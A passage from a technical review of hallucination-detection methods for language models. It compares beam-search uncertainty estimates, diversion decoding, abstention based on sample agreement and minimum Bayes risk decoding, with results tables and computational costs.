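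The beam estimate has no random error, but it ignores every text outside the beam. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that it must be more accurate than random sampling when the beam holds more than $1-1/(2\sqrt{M})$ of the total probability, or 84.2% for ten candidates. But their proof compares only the largest possible errors. Suppose the beam holds 85% of the probability, all its texts agree with the answer, and all other texts contradict it. The true value of $U$ is 0.15 and the beam estimate is 0, an error of 0.15. Ten random samples would have a typical error of 0.11. A threshold of $M/(M+1)$, or 90.9% for ten candidates, does guarantee that the beam estimate is more accurate whenever texts inside and outside the beam differ on average.

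The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The table shows how well the uncertainty score ranked answers by quality, averaged over six sets of questions. A value of 0 means the ranking was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect.

| Model | Ten random samples | Ten beam candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.379 | 0.417 |
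| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.327 | 0.355 |

Beam search helped in every model, by at most 0.05. For the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the average token entropy of a single answer scored 0.317, better than either method. In a separate test, beam search's advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, where random samples repeat less often.

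### Forcing a different answer

Diversion decoding looks for an alternative answer more directly. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that first records the model's greedy answer. The program then asks the question again and rejects any token that makes the new answer too similar to the first, taking the next most likely token instead. When asked for the capital of France, the model kept answering "Paris" in different forms, including "Par-ee". When asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it switched from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections.

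A small classifier turns this resistance into a score, using features such as the number of rejected tokens and their probabilities. On trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.747 for Llama 2 7B and 0.785 for the 13B model, compared with 0.719 and 0.721 for semantic entropy. The method generated a median of 3.6 times as many tokens as the original answer, while semantic entropy with ten samples generated ten times as many.

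The comparison favours diversion decoding, because its classifier was trained on 1,300 questions from the same collection, while semantic entropy needs no training. Farquhar and colleagues found that their trained classifier became less accurate on unfamiliar types of question. Resistance is also a measure of confidence, so a model would probably show as much resistance for a confident error as for the correct answer "Paris".

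### Searching for disagreement

Searching for the most probable text reduces invented facts only if probable texts tend to be true. Using search to check whether answers disagree depends on a weaker condition, that answers vary more when the model is wrong. This may be why beam search had mixed effects on the accuracy of instruction-tuned models but improved the uncertainty estimates in all six models that Fadeeva and colleagues tested. Neither use of search helps when the model gives nearly all the probability to one false answer.

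Disagreement between samples is most useful as a reason to abstain. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of questions, and for each of the rest it guesses among ten equally likely answers, one of which is right. With one sample per question, it gets 55% right and 45% wrong. If it answers only when two samples agree, it gets 50.5% right and 4.5% wrong, and abstains on 45%. The rule works by separating the questions the model can answer from those it can't. A guess that two samples share is still right only one time in ten. When Kalai and colleagues tested the same rule on GPT-5, wrong answers also fell far more than correct ones.

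Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, found that the expected risk from minimum Bayes risk decoding can also help decide when a model should decline to answer. They combined the outputs of several models, which tended to help more when the outputs were more diverse.

All these methods take more computation than generating a single answer. Semantic entropy with ten samples requires comparing 9 pairs of answers if all agree and 45 if all differ. Minimum Bayes risk decoding makes 100 comparisons for ten candidates. With ten candidates from each of five models, Daheim and colleagues' formulas give 2,500 comparisons, or 500 with a more efficient version.

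The number of answers a method generates is only a rough guide to how long it takes. Gupta and colleagues found that their own method, which asks the model again about each key fact, made 3.8 calls and took 9.5 seconds per question with Llama 3.1 8B. A method that compares 20 samples took 13.4 seconds, and one that compares the internal activity behind 10 samples took 4.9 seconds.

The choice of method also depends on the level of access to the model. Sampling and comparing answers works with any hosted model that returns text, even one that fixes the temperature at 1. Beam-based estimates and diversion decoding need token probabilities and control over each decoding step, so in practice they are mostly limited to open-weight models.
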